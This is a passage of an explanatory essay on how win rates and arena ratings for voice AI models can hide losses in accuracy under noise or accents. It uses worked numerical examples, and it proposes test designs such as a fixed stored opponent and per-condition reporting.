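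Researchers could measure the risk by having people mark the requests that each model misheard, then counting how often judges make the same mistakes when they share the model's encoder and when they don't. Until someone does, it is safer to give the judge a human-checked transcript of the request. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, the person who recorded the request also wrote the requirements for the answer, so the judge doesn't have to hear the request.

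## Can a win rate show that a model is robust?

A win rate can't show that a model is robust unless the opponent's quality stays the same when the audio changes. The win rate depends on the gap between the two models, which can stay the same while both get much worse.

### The same lead in quiet and in noise

Suppose that model A answers a share p of requests correctly and model B a share q. A correct answer beats a wrong one, and voters call a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong. A's wins then exceed its losses by p − q, because the requests that both models get right cancel out. With ties counted as half a win, this gives

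A's win rate = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

In this invented example, noise reduces both models' accuracy by 40 percentage points. The four middle rows assume that the two models' errors are unrelated, but the win rate doesn't depend on this assumption.

| | Quiet | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| B's accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Only A is right | 18% | 30% |
| Only B is right | 8% | 20% |
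| Both are right | 72% | 20% |
| Both are wrong | 2% | 30% |
| A's win rate | 55% | 55% |

The win rate doesn't show that A now fails half the time. It can even rise as a model gets worse. If noise cut A's accuracy from 90% to 60% and B's to 40%, A's win rate would rise to 60%.

Ratings have the same limitation, because they only measure how strong models are relative to each other. If noise weakened every model equally, the leaderboard would not change.

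Leaving out the ties doesn't help, because A would then win 69% of the decided votes in quiet (18 of 26) and 60% in noise (30 of 50). A would look less robust than B, although both lost 40 points. The Speech Agent Arena makes callers choose a winner. If they chose at random whenever both calls went equally well or badly, A's win rate would be 55% again.

Real voters also notice how good or bad an answer is, so the formula is a simplification. But any vote that records only which answer was better has this problem.

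### What the ties could reveal

Ties contain some of the missing information. In the example, the share of requests that both models get wrong rises from 2% to 30%. Voice Showdown lets voters choose "both good" or "both bad", but Gosai and colleagues count either choice as half a win. Publishing the shares of "both good" and "both bad" votes separately for quiet and noisy recordings would reveal a drop like the one in the example, and the platform already collects these votes.

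Those shares are comparable only if the requests are similar. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 votes from LMArena and found that ties were more likely when a request was very easy or had a single objective answer. If people ask simpler questions on a noisy street, the share of ties could change for that reason alone.

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all comparing fixed versions of text models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

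The increase also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and remained after they controlled for the difficulty and language of the requests. They couldn't read the requests, so harder questions may still explain some of the increase. The stronger model's share of the decided votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become less satisfied with both answers without changing their minds about which was better, and a ranking based on the decided votes would not have shown this drop in satisfaction.

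Pairwise votes stayed stable while absolute judgements drifted, which is a good reason to use them for rankings. The drift also means that a "both bad" rate from noisy recordings in August can't be compared with one from quiet recordings in January. The researchers removed most of the drift by estimating it from other pairs of unchanged models in the same month. For 18 models with enough votes, this reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

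### When the mix of recordings changes

A single win rate also combines votes from different conditions. If a share s of the comparisons are quiet, then

pooled win rate = s × quiet win rate + (1 − s) × noisy win rate

Suppose A wins 60% of quiet comparisons and 40% of noisy ones:

| Share of votes from quiet recordings | A's pooled win rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50% |
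| 30% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% |

On the Elo scale, A goes from 42 points ahead to 28 points behind, although neither model has changed. This could happen if an arena that people had mostly used at their desks released a phone app. More votes would make the pooled figure more precise, but it would still apply only to that mix of recordings.

If A beats B in every condition, pooling their direct comparisons can't reverse the result. But pooling can reverse it when each model is compared with a third one under a different mix of conditions. Suppose A beats model C 70% of the time in quiet and 45% in noise, while B beats C 65% and 40% of the time. A does better in both conditions. But if 80% of A's comparisons with C are in noise and 80% of B's are in quiet, A's pooled win rate against C is 50% and B's is 60%. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

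Voice Showdown could be open to this problem because each comparison includes the model the user has already chosen. If people in noisy places or speakers of a certain language favour one model, that model will receive more of their recordings than its rivals. Both models in a comparison receive the same recording, so each vote is fair, but the ratings also depend on indirect comparisons through other models.

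### Who is left to vote?

An arena collects votes only from people who still use it, so a model's win rate can rise when users it serves poorly leave. Suppose 20% of users have an accent that model A handles worse than model B, and A wins 40% of their votes and 60% of everyone else's, for an overall win rate of 56%. If half of the users with that accent leave because the platform's models keep misrecognizing their speech, they make up only 11% of the remaining users, and A's win rate rises to 58%.

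VentureBeat reports that Scale had offered its platform to more than 500,000 annotators and that about 300,000 had submitted at least one prompt. These figures don't show how many stopped because a model misunderstood them. People can also leave partway through a conversation. In Voice Showdown, poor content replaced mishearing as the main problem in long conversations. One possible reason is that people who were misheard at the start rarely reached an eleventh turn.

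Voice Showdown also excludes recordings under five seconds and fillers such as "okay" and "thanks". This is reasonable for a vote, because two replies to "thanks" give voters little to compare. But the excluded recordings are probably among the hardest to understand, since mishearing was already the main problem on prompts under ten seconds. A phone agent has to understand short answers like "yes" or "the second one".

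The Speech Agent Arena has a different filter. Before calculating how often a model completes its task, Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge to remove calls in which the caller abandoned the task or the record is unclear. The judge is instructed to keep calls in which the model misunderstood the caller, so this step shouldn't hide mishearing. The next step is more lenient, because a plausible variation of the caller's name doesn't count as a failure unless the caller spelled it. The transcript, not the model, could be wrong. A booking for "Joan Mitchell" could therefore pass even if the caller's name is Joanne.

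### Voters who disagree

Neither Voice Showdown nor the Speech Agent Arena publishes win rates by accent or noise level. Voice Showdown does publish win rates by language, but for noise it reports only how often models misheard. The closest statistical work is on text models, where researchers have examined what is lost in a single ranking when groups of voters disagree.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of one model beating another is the same for every user. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that this assumption conflicts with real differences in preference, and proposes rankings that represent different groups fairly. It considers a user who tries the top three models to find one they like. If most voters on a voice arena speak in quiet rooms, the top three could all be models that do well in quiet rooms, and someone on a building site might find none of them useful.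 A fairer list would include a model that works well in noise, even if most voters prefer others.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such groups in about 89,000 decided votes on 52 text models in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last with speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings for single languages separated the models much more clearly than rankings based on random groups of votes, which suggests the differences between languages are real.

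Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that 72% of the decided votes cancel out, because another person chose the opposite winner from the same pair. But 72% would also cancel out if voters agreed that every match should split 64 to 36. They also found that five rankings together could account for 96% of votes, compared with 21% for one overall ranking. But a vote counts if any of the five rankings predicts it with enough confidence, so one ranking and its exact reverse could account for almost every vote. The result therefore doesn't show that there are five kinds of voter. Some of the language groups had as few as 50 votes, too few to rank 52 models reliably.

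Recruiting voters by group gives better control over who is included. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country. A voice arena could recruit by accent, age and usual surroundings in the same way.

Even so, small groups can have too few votes for a precise win rate. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used data from the same project to study disagreement between groups. After the researchers narrowed the data to 15 models, one ethnic group had 14,266 votes and another had only 1,392. The smaller group averaged about 13 votes for each of the 105 pairs of models, so the margin of error for a pair's win rate is about 27 percentage points. The Speech Agent Arena has a similar problem. According to Artificial Analysis, its top-rated model has taken part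 in 768 comparisons, an average of about 38 with each of its 20 rivals. Dividing those by accent or noise would leave too few to be useful.

### What live votes are good for

Live votes have advantages that a controlled test can't easily match. Gosai and colleagues point out that people on Voice Showdown speak in their own accents, with background noise and half-finished sentences. Most of their requests are also too open-ended for anyone to write a complete list of correct answers.

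People also run into problems that a test designer might not think of. On Voice Showdown, some models replied to an English request in another language because the user had spoken that language earlier in the conversation. A benchmark of separate English questions would miss this, as would a test that used one language per speaker. Once the problem is known, researchers can write a test to measure how often it happens.

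A vote can also reflect problems that a measure of success leaves out. In the café-noise test by Bogavelli and colleagues, end-to-end models' task completion rate was only 4 percentage points lower than on clean calls, but the share of calls that met the standard for a good experience fell by 16 points. To meet that standard, an agent had to respond at the right time, keep its answers short and move the conversation forward. Software and AI judges gave these scores rather than callers, but a caller would probably notice if an agent kept interrupting or went silent.

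### A fixed opponent

The formula suggests a way to make votes measure robustness. If B's accuracy stays the same while A's falls, A's win rate falls by half as much as its accuracy. Researchers can arrange this by storing one answer to each request and using it as the opponent in every condition. Here are the models from the first example again, with a stored answer that is always correct:

| Comparison | Quiet | Noisy |
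|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 55% |
| A against the stored answer | 45% | 25% |
| B against the stored answer | 40% | 20% |

Both models' win rates now fall by 20 points, which corresponds to the 40 points of accuracy they lost. In practice, a stored answer of middling quality would work better than a perfect one, because voters would choose a perfect answer nearly every time, leaving a model's win rate little room to fall.

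Fixing one model's rating, as both voice arenas do, doesn't have the same effect. It keeps the scale in place, but the model with the fixed rating also has to understand the noisy recordings. Artificial Analysis' index converts each preference rating into an expected win rate against an opponent rated 800, so the leading model's 1,046 points become about 80%. This percentage doesn't measure how many calls went well, even though it looks like an absolute score.

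Another possible opponent is the same model's answer to a cleaner recording. The win rate of the clean answer is then

0.5 + (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / 2

This is 70% for both A and B, so both have lost 40 points. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested accents this way, by having judges compare one model's answers to the same question asked in different voices. This method measures the drop directly, but not whether the answers were good to begin with. A model that was wrong every time would score 50% and look perfectly robust, so the test also needs an absolute measure of success.

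### A test that combines votes and success

A combined test could start with several speakers from each accent and age group. Each speaker would get a situation, such as needing to change a train ticket, and make the request in their own words, once in quiet and once while hearing café noise through headphones. People speak differently when they hear noise, and the headphones would keep it out of the recording, so researchers could add it afterwards at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. Adding noise to the quiet recording too would let them separate the effect of the noise from the change in how the person speaks.

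Every model would answer every recording. Raters who don't know the condition would have to say whether each answer or the stored one is better. They would also judge separately whether each answer is acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend asking for both judgements. Someone who knows what the speaker wanted would write the success criteria in advance, so that a fluent answer to the wrong question fails.

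The results should include win rates, acceptability and success for each condition, with margins of error. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent votes. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair under four conditions would take about 23,000 votes. Comparing each model only with the stored answer would take about 9,200. A real test would need more votes, because votes about the same speaker or request aren't independent.

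A drop is easier to detect when every condition uses the same requests. Bogavelli and colleagues repeated their simulated calls with noise or an accent and calculated the change in each scenario. If the noise or accent made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. They therefore compared the actual average change with the averages they got by randomly switching gains and losses, and corrected for the number of comparisons. The same method would work for votes if all the votes about one speaker were switched together.

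Sierra's τ-Entity test gives an agent one score for success across three audio conditions. According to Artificial Analysis, each of its 200 tasks has the agent phone a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as a name or a date. A task counts only if the agent gets the detail right with regular audio, with heavy noise on the line and with heavy changes to the caller's speech, so good results on clear calls can't make up for failures on bad ones. But the combined score can be hard to interpret. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in each condition would score 90% if it failed the same tasks in all three conditions, and 73% (0.9³) if its failures were unrelated. Readers also need the success rate for each condition to see which one causes the most trouble.

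A stored answer works for single requests but not for live conversations, because it can't respond to what the caller says next. To test live conversations, the operators of the Speech Agent Arena could randomly assign each participant quiet or noisy background sound, play it during both calls, and publish preferences and success rates for each condition. Artificial Analysis already asks participants to report listening or language problems, so it could also check whether these are more common with noisy backgrounds.
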